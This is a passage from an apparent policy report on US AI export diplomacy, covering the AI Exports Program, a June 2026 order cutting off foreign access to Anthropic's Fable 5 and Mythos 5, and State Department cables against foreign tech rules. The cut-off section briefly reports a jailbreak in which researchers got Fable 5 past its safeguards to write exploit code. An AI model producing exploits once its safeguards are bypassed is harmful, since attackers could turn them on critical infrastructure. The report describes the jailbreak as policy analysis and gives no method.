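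Commerce tried to address the problem in its call for proposals by requiring applicants to identify their foreign competitors in each market. Applicants would generally have a stronger case where American support could "materially influence" a customer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But Commerce can approve a package for any market, and applicants did not need to name a buyer, so officials were judging whether their help would matter before they knew what the deal was.

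The on-demand route could make this easier to judge, because each application will concern a particular opportunity. Officials can ask who else is bidding, what the customer dislikes about the American offer and whether a loan would change its mind. But companies may mostly bring deals they are already close to signing, since those are the easiest to describe.

The government usually measures its success by adding up the deals it supported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the Commerce Department's advocacy with $383 billion in deals across all industries since January 2025, and says this is more than five times the Biden administration's total over the same length of time. Like the State Department's own total, this figure does not show how much of the business depended on official support.

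An Institute for Progress report that Winter-Levy also worked on suggests more useful measures, including how soon a data centre starts operating, how much of its capacity customers use, whether they renew their cloud contracts and how much private money federal financing attracts. These would show which announced projects were never carried out, but not whether a company needed help, so officials should also record the competing offer and what their support changed.

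The think tank also recommends concentrating the money on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, rather than subsidising further expansion in the Gulf or the European Union. Two of those three countries are now on Commerce's list of countries that need chip licences, but an American consortium could still serve them through data centres that an American company operates.

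The administration argues that AI exports serve national strategy as well as company profits. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. The executive order also aims to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. On this view, whether an American product arrives before a Chinese one matters more than whether it would have sold eventually, because customers seldom replace a system that works.

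The UAE deal partly supports this argument. G42 had the money and Nvidia had the chips, but the sale needed the US government's permission. The government's main contribution was therefore to lift its own restriction. In a poorer country with no such restriction, it would have to offer something else, such as a loan guarantee or a study of whether the local power grid could support a data centre. Such help can cost little, and it is more likely to produce a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

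### Competition from Chinese open-weight models

The programme's hardest competition may come from Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, noted in August that several recent ones were competing close to the technological frontier and that people around the world were adopting them. The American programme was still in its "inception phase" a year after the order.

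Even with a free model, the hospitals in the earlier example would still have to cover the cost of servers, security, an application and staff to run them. But they could pay a local company to set up a Chinese model on equipment they already owned, and avoid a continuing charge for using an American one. The developer also couldn't take the model away from them, which has mattered more to buyers since the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models.

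China is also trying to compete in hardware. Alper and Nellis reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model in April 2026 tailored to chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. A customer could then get both the model and the chips without using any American technology. American chips remain a major advantage in large data centres, but the Institute for Progress thinks China could win smaller markets by combining a modest number of chips with other equipment.

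Selling chips alone would not keep Chinese software out, because a customer can run a Chinese model on American hardware. The think tank therefore prefers cloud services that American companies operate. These companies earn money for as long as customers use the service, and they can check who their customers are and cut off anyone who misuses the computing power.

Many governments, however, are trying to avoid this kind of control. The Institute for Progress writes that most countries want American technology without becoming dependent on it, and that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to deal with both the United States and China. It suggests putting data centres inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a chip is processing it. It also suggests giving governments tools to test American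 models themselves.

These measures would protect a customer's data but would not guarantee continued service. An American open-weight model could reassure a cautious government more, because the government could keep its own copy. The programme's rules allow consortia to offer one, though its developer would give up some of the recurring income that makes cloud services attractive.

Diplomats will also have to be careful about how they present the programme. The executive order lists securing America's "continued technological dominance" among its aims. The Institute for Progress warns that such language may put off foreign customers and recommends talking about the practical problems a product can solve. A health minister choosing between an American package and a free Chinese model will probably care more about price, translation quality and who will repair the system when it fails.

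## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable American models, which the company had released three days earlier. The American AI Exports Program was still taking applications at the time. The restrictions lasted 18 days and applied to allies as well as adversaries. During that period, the State Department was urging other governments to build on American AI.

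### What Commerce ordered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

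The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

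Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit, and all of them could. If that is right, the order could not have kept this capability from foreigners.

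Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Officials may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about what the next one might allow. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both its original and its revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

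The cut-off affected some of the United States' closest partners. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*, it applied to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and reportedly to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that around 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in their systems. Some of the organisations with access to Mythos worked in health care, communications, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). The order did not name the preview model, so it is unclear how much these organisations lost.

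### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls Commerce's action against Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

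Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either covers ordinary use of a model. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This applies only if the company releases the technology itself, for example by handing over source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

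The department would probably reply that users can copy a model by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the essay points out that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is also laborious, more strictly. Commerce had a better case regarding the Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

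On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for identifying emerging technologies, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

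### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce dropped the order's licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
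| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

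Anthropic also committed to give US officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. It is unclear whether Commerce required these commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Allied governments received no comparable commitments, and nobody promised them notice of a future cut-off.

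The episode also made the president's voluntary scheme for sharing models before release look less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

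### The diplomats' problem

The State Department had no formal power to stop the order. It reviews export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from State, the Pentagon or the Energy Department. Anthropic's account of its work with the government on the June executive order mentions the Treasury, Commerce, two White House offices and unnamed national security agencies, but does not name the State Department.

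Fable 5 was still switched off when the State Department hosted the Pax Silica summit on 25 June. Axios reported that Under Secretary Jacob Helberg used the week to criticise digital sovereignty, the push for countries to build their own AI infrastructure, as "backward and counterproductive". That was hard to argue to governments whose citizens had lost access to an American model 13 days earlier.

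Helberg did not respond to questions about Anthropic at the summit, according to The National. A department representative told the newspaper that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive" and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. The two goals are compatible in principle, as when the United States sells advanced chips to the Gulf under security conditions. But buyers can plan around a licence requirement they know about in advance, and Anthropic's foreign customers had no chance to plan for the cut-off.

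Helberg gave a fuller explanation in July, which Seth (2026) reported in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*. He said officials did not want cyberattacks on "our critical infrastructure or the critical infrastructure of our allies", and had wanted a sensible way to release the technology. The concern was reasonable, because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But it does not explain why Commerce treated a power company in an allied country like a possible attacker. Commerce could have exempted selected allied institutions, as it did for American ones on 26 June.

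### How allies reacted

Britain asked for an exemption over the first weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission's technology sovereignty spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

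The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. French President Emmanuel Macron called the limits a "bad thing" and the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards.

At the summit, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026)). The heads of the AI companies also attended. Macron had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned separate meetings with OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Amodei could not restore access without the Commerce Department's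 permission.

Many European politicians said Europe needed more AI of its own. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) found such calls from politicians as far apart as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Dutch politician Geert Wilders. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

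Experts were less sure what to do. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested pursuing smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. A paper from the University of Surrey recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract offers little protection against an export order. Such guarantees are probably the quickest remedy, but they depend on the US government honouring them.

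Some analysts thought the United States had hurt itself. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut global safety and governance. Others expected more countries to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect the spread of American technology.

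### Did anyone change their plans?

France is the best candidate. Within days of the cut-off, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI and a single chatbot for about a million state employees (The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*). He also said France should not rely on tools developed by foreign powers.

But the chatbot was already under way. It uses models from the French company Mistral, and Lecornu said it was moving to a full launch after an "experimentation phase", according to Zeta's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears*. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (April 2026) describes a plan to equip 10,000 civil servants with its assistant and eventually offer it to all 5.7 million public servants. The cut-off may have affected the timing or the way Lecornu presented the money, but a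 government can rarely plan €655 million of spending in a few days.

France's domestic intelligence agency also decided to end its contract with Palantir. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* noted that the decision followed the cut-off, but the timing does not show that the cut-off caused it. European security agencies had worried about Palantir for months, and German media reported in April that Germany's armed forces would not give Palantir contracts.

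The EU's main response, a technology sovereignty package, predates the order. The European Commission published it on 3 June, and it aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reported that it targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission had not settled how to finance it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

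Governments kept trying to get American models after the cut-off. The EU and Germany joined Pax Silica less than two weeks later. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA could not use it, and Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it before release.

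No government or large company appears to have said publicly that it replaced Fable 5 with a Chinese model because of the order. That does not disprove the predictions, because large organisations often take more than a few months to change suppliers, and a cautious buyer may choose a different model for its next project without explaining why. So far, the cut-off has clearly changed what allied politicians say about American AI, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what their governments buy.

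### The Paris Call: company diplomacy without Washington

AI companies can also make promises directly to foreign governments. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting Macron hosted. Around 50 people joined by video, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

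Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. A Dutch version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. At least five of the nine governments also belong to Pax Silica, so they evidently see no conflict between membership and signing the statement.

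Under the declaration, developers commit to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks;
- support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training.

The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers.

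The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no shared limit on acceptable risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives companies considerable room to decide when to accept outside testing. Pax Silica's declarations are just as loose, but in Paris the companies themselves signed specific promises alongside heads of government.

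Those promises are in tension with Helberg's call in June for less emphasis on restricting AI. Five months later, three of the largest American AI companies endorsed "rigorous safety standards" overseen by national authorities. They may have wanted predictable rules in markets where they sell, since the declaration also calls for a clear regulatory framework and legal certainty for AI companies.

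The signatories reaffirmed an interest in making advanced AI "widely available to all". But the companies did not promise to keep serving foreign customers if the US government ordered another cut-off, and they could not have kept such a promise without breaking American law.

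## Diplomats arguing against foreign rules on American technology companies

American diplomats also argue against foreign laws that could make American technology companies lose money or customers. Between August 2025 and November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent embassies at least five cables about such laws or about foreign rivals and critics of American technology.

### How an instruction reaches a foreign ministry

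The cable gives embassies an objective, a set of talking points and sometimes a deadline. If it is marked as an "action request", they have to act on it. An embassy officer asks to meet the ministry or regulator responsible for the law, makes the arguments and may leave a written summary. Diplomats call this kind of formal approach a demarche. The officer then reports the reply to Washington, where officials decide whether to press harder.

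The department did not publish the five cables, but Reuters saw them and reported on them. The lobbying has an official basis in the July 2025 order on AI exports, which directs the Secretary to analyse foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage.

| Date of cable | Task for diplomats | Companies likely to gain | Change in foreign rules by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Seek repeal or amendment of the EU's Digital Services Act | Large platforms, such as those of Meta, X and Google | None known to result from the cable |
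| 18 February 2026 | Oppose laws that keep data within a country | Cloud and AI providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI | None known to result from the cable |
| 24 April 2026 | Warn governments about Chinese copying of American models | Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | The cable opposed no particular rule |
| 16 July 2026 | Rebut talk of a "kill switch" and oppose digital sovereignty | AI developers and cloud providers | None known to result from the cable |
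| 23 November 2026 | Defend American access to data held abroad | Cloud providers | Too early to tell; the deadline for raising it is 19 December |

### The campaign against the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms in the EU to do more about illegal content. Reuters' *Exclusive-Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025) reported on a State Department cable that told diplomats to lobby against the DSA and accused the EU of "undue" restrictions on freedom of expression. The administration also objected to the costs for American companies.

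According to StratNews Global's *Rubio Directs U.S. Diplomats To Campaign Against EU Tech Law*, diplomats were told to propose changes such as a narrower definition of illegal content, lower fines or none, and less reliance on "trusted flaggers", the organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal posts. Embassies also had to look into claims of censorship, such as arrests and account suspensions, and prioritise cases that affected Americans.

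Meta had already made much the same argument as the department, calling the act censorship of its platforms. The DSA can apply to a chatbot or image generator built into a large social network or search engine, although it is not an AI law.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU's digital laws would not change and were "not on the table" in trade talks with the United States. In December 2025, four months after the cable, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act.

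### Why data-location laws matter to AI companies

The February 2026 cable concerned laws on where companies may keep personal or government data and who they may share it with. Rubio wrote that such laws would "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services", raise costs and make censorship easier, according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). He told diplomats to track new proposals and promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States and several partners founded in 2022 to keep data moving between countries. He also criticised the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data abroad but does not generally require companies to store it in Europe.

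The department did not comment on the cable but confirmed the policy, telling Reuters that it wanted to counter "unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

To see how these laws affect an AI company, suppose a labour ministry wants an assistant that drafts replies to people claiming benefits. An American company runs the model in a data centre in another country. When an official asks for a draft, the software sends the claimant's file to that data centre, and the model sends back a reply. The company may keep a copy for a few weeks to check for misuse.

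If a law requires a ministry's data to stay in the country, the AI company serving the ministry needs chips there. Suppose the ministry needs 50 chips at its busiest hour but only 10 on average. Other customers can use the spare chips in a shared data centre, but in a local one built for the ministry alone, 40 would be idle on average, and the hardware cost of each reply could be about five times as high. A large country has enough other customers to use the spare chips, but a small one may not.

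A stricter law might require a supplier that foreign governments cannot order to hand over data. A local data centre would not help the American company meet that requirement, because the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American investigators demand data that a company controls wherever it is stored. A prosecutor in New York investigating one of the claimants could therefore obtain the file from a server next door to the ministry.

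The company could let a local firm run the model on the firm's servers, but it would have to trust the firm with the model's weights. The ministry could also run an open-weight model without any American company. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is one reason the State Department cares about the outcome.

### The "kill switch" and the CLOUD Act

In the July cable, Rubio responded to the alarm over the June cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models, without mentioning the company. Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) quoted his argument that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology or testing it for 30 days was not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button".

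That is a poor description of the June order, which covered every use of the two models by foreigners. Rubio had a better case for calling the fear exaggerated, because the order was short-lived and did not cover Anthropic's older models.

Rubio also defined "digital sovereignty" broadly enough to cover almost any law that is inconvenient for an American platform. The definition included limits on market access, requirements to keep data or operations in a country, fees for using telecommunications networks, and local rules on content moderation. On AI, diplomats were to present American products as the best available and describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money.

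One talking point for buyers of American AI infrastructure was "They build it. It's yours." A government can own the building and the chips, but it still depends on the developer to supply a closed model, and on the US government to let the developer do so.

The November cable was about the CLOUD Act itself. Rubio gave diplomats until 19 December to raise it with their hosts, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026). They were to make three points:

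- American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and review by a judge.
- Many other countries also demand data from across borders.
- China's data laws are different because companies there have no due process or right of appeal.

In *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, Jennifer Daskal (2026) likewise argues that critics have misread the law, which also lets foreign governments sign agreements to request data directly from American companies. Rubio was right to complain that the comparison with China is unfair to the United States, but the safeguards are weaker for foreigners than the talking points suggest. EconoTimes (2026) explained that a company can ask a court to cancel certain orders that might break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, which must have one of these agreements with Washington. Britain and Australia do, but most countries do not. Even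 when a company can challenge an order this way, an American judge decides the case, rather than a judge from the foreign ministry's own country.

Rubio named two European measures that worried him. France's SecNumCloud certificate, for cloud providers that handle sensitive government data, requires them to be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set Europe-wide sovereignty criteria for public purchasing. EU governments aim to adopt it in late 2027, so American diplomats still have about a year to influence the text.

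Trump has made their task harder. Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech* (2026) reported in a photo caption that he had vowed to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, though he did not explain how. The photo was taken on 20 November, three days before the cable. Under such a tax, a company that built a local data centre to satisfy a foreign ministry could be penalised at home.

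### The warning about copied models

The April cable differed in asking governments to be wary of a product. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the State Department instructed posts worldwide to raise concerns about the "extraction and distillation" of American models by Chinese companies. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department separately asked its embassy in Beijing to raise the matter with China.

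OpenAI had already warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models. The company and other developers of closed models would gain if foreign buyers avoided cheaper Chinese products. The cable's stated aim was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork" for possible further action.

The department made two claims that a buyer can test. The first was that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks but lack their full performance. That may be true of some models, but the gap is not always large on important tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 produced the same software exploit as Fable 5. The second claim was that the copying campaigns deliberately remove security protections. A ministry could check this by trying harmful requests on a distilled model and its original, and the department would be more persuasive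 if it published such tests.

China's embassy called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on data collected from the web and did not intentionally use material generated by OpenAI's models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the dispute had let the United States extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy.

Before the cable, many Western and some Asian governments had banned officials from using DeepSeek, but they cited data privacy. That concern is strongest when a user sends data to DeepSeek's own service, and much weaker when a government downloads the model and runs it on its own servers.

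### Open markets or democratic choice?

The department's economic argument has some support. In testimony for the House Ways and Means Committee, Nigel Cory cited research finding that data-location rules harm 13 of the 14 controls in a leading cybersecurity standard. For example, a bank that cannot combine records from several countries may find it harder to spot cross-border fraud.

The free-speech argument is strongest against authoritarian governments. Law professor Michael Geist's *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026) lists the data and cloud rules that American trade officials objected to this year. Russia requires foreign hosting companies to open local offices and identify their clients, and Saudi Arabia's regulator can make cloud providers install government filtering software. Police in such countries can get data more easily when it is stored there.

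But the same list includes more than 30 countries, many of them democracies. Canada has proposed keeping government cloud data in the country, with providers that foreign laws cannot force to disclose it without Canada's consent. Japan is spending ¥72.5 billion on sovereign AI infrastructure, mostly for domestic companies. The list also includes at least eight signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, counting the EU as one. Geist criticises American officials for treating legitimate security measures the same as protectionism, and for failing to mention that the CLOUD Act prompted many of the rules.

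European officials reply that voters chose the governments that write these laws, and that the laws apply to everyone who does business in Europe. They also worry about depending on foreign technology. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that "can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the June order but told Reuters that Trump's use of tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries made it hard for the department to win support for its position.

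American pressure may also make the problem worse. The Dutch cloud expert Bert Hubert said the previous administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one was demanding they ignore their own privacy rules. In a letter published by AlgorithmWatch, European campaign groups urged the Commission to continue its investigations of American technology companies and consider retaliation, including export controls on critical European technology.

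American pressure has worked at least once. El Salvador used to require companies to store credit histories on site, but began allowing cloud storage in 2025 after the United States raised the issue in trade negotiations. El Salvador stood to gain a trade deal and had little power to resist. The EU has a much larger market to bargain with, which may be why it has conceded less.

### National interest or company interest?

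The interests of the United States and its technology companies often overlap, since American cloud sales bring in tax and support jobs. One way to separate them is to ask whether a foreign rule treats American companies worse than local ones. SecNumCloud does, because of its ownership limit, so any American government would have reason to object. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms above a certain number of users, including European ones such as the clothing retailer Zalando, so the national-interest case against that law is weaker, unless one accepts the free-speech argument.

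The US government also restricts where some of its own data is kept. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States or on military premises, and the State Department runs StateChat in a closed environment that it controls. It is hard to call a foreign ministry protectionist for wanting the same for its most sensitive files, though the charge would be more plausible against a rule that covered every public contract.

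Official positions can also change when the foreign law has not. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade* notes that the US government's 2024 report on trade barriers dropped the EU's GDPR and Digital Markets Act. The 2025 report listed such laws again. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calls the result a "corporate hit list" and argues that Americans would benefit if other countries enforced strong privacy and competition rules. Its view of the public interest is as political as the administration's, but the reversal shows that US objections to foreign laws depend heavily on who is in office.

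### What is on record about industry's part

The Office of the US Trade Representative prepares the trade barriers report each year with other agencies and US embassies, and invites public comments (USTR, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, listed 516 enacted or proposed digital barriers in 61 countries in its submission for the 2026 edition, and welcomed the published report (CCIA, 2026). The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) devotes about 16 pages to the EU. Anyone can compare these submissions with the final report to see which complaints the government adopted.

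Reuters did not report who drafted the cables' talking points or whether any company suggested the wording. The DSA cable resembles Meta's complaints, and the distillation cable resembles OpenAI's warning. These similarities do not prove that either company was involved, because officials could have drawn on public statements. Lobbyists must disclose in quarterly reports which agencies they contacted and on what issues, but not what they asked for.

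The department could publish its talking points after diplomats have delivered them, with a list of the companies and groups it consulted. It would have to withhold any fallback negotiating positions, but it has little reason to hide its main arguments from Americans, since they are meant for foreign officials.

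## The case for quick arrangements and the case against

Officials can write a cable or a memorandum in days. Budgets and treaties take much longer, and defenders of quick arrangements think the State Department cannot wait for them while AI keeps changing. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI changes faster than Congress passes budgets or governments negotiate treaties.
2. Companies know far more about AI than diplomats do.
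3. Slow arrangements therefore buy or promise things that are out of date by the time they take effect.
4. The department can easily correct or abandon a quick arrangement that fails.

If these premises are right, the department should prefer memoranda, declarations and short competitions to long procurements, detailed appropriations and treaties. Each is partly true, but together they support a narrower conclusion.

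### How slow are the slow forms?

Budgets are slow. The House Appropriations Committee approved a State Department spending bill for fiscal year 2027 on 28 April 2026, by 35 votes to 27, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 National Security, Department of State Appropriations Act* (2026). The full House passed the bill on 15 July and merged it with an unrelated bill on voter identification, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1 between the House committee's vote and the release of the Senate text.

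Treaties are slower. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2019 to start drafting a cybercrime treaty, which was adopted in 2024. Love-Grayer told Congress that the department led the American effort in the negotiations. The treaty takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

The table compares these times with some from the department's AI work.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| StateChat's switch from Claude to GPT-4.1 | One week |
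| Application period for the Silicon Highway | About seven weeks |
| New version of Anthropic's Mythos model | About three months |
| First call for projects under the 2024 partnership with eight companies | More than three months after the launch |
| StateChat's security authorisation | About a year |
| Fiscal 2027 budget | Over seven months since the House committee's vote, and still unfinished in early December |
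| UN cybercrime treaty | Five years from the decision to draft it |

Informal arrangements can take longer than formal ones. The 2024 partnership was based on a memorandum, yet it took longer to ask for project ideas than the Silicon Highway's formal competition took to open and close. The fastest change in the table, StateChat's, happened in a system the department had spent years preparing.

Slow budgeting also does less harm than the dates suggest, because Congress mostly funds broad accounts rather than particular products, and some of the money remains available for years. Pax Silica, for example, draws on a 2022 appropriation.

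The House would also give the department some flexibility in how it spends money, though less than the administration wants. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) reports that the administration asked for $5 billion for an "America First Opportunity Fund", which could pay for many kinds of economic aid. The House bill would provide up to $1.5 billion.

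A contract becomes outdated quickly only if it ties the department to a particular product. A contract for access to several models, with the right to replace them, would last longer. The same applies to treaties. A duty to share evidence about a cyberattack still makes sense after attackers change their software, but a list of permitted AI models would be obsolete before most countries had ratified it.

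### What companies know, and the Belfer Center proposals

Companies know more than the department about how their models work and what the next ones will do, but diplomats can learn a good deal by using the models. Nathaniel Fick, then the department's cyber ambassador, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to write his talking points for a meeting in Spain. He found them "close enough to be scary" to the ones his staff had prepared.

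Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, retells that story to argue that the department should build its AI infrastructure now. The paper, by a former diplomat, came out in December 2025 from Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on international affairs. Slunkin expects foreign services that adopt AI late to lose influence, because AI shortens the time available to react to a crisis. He proposes:

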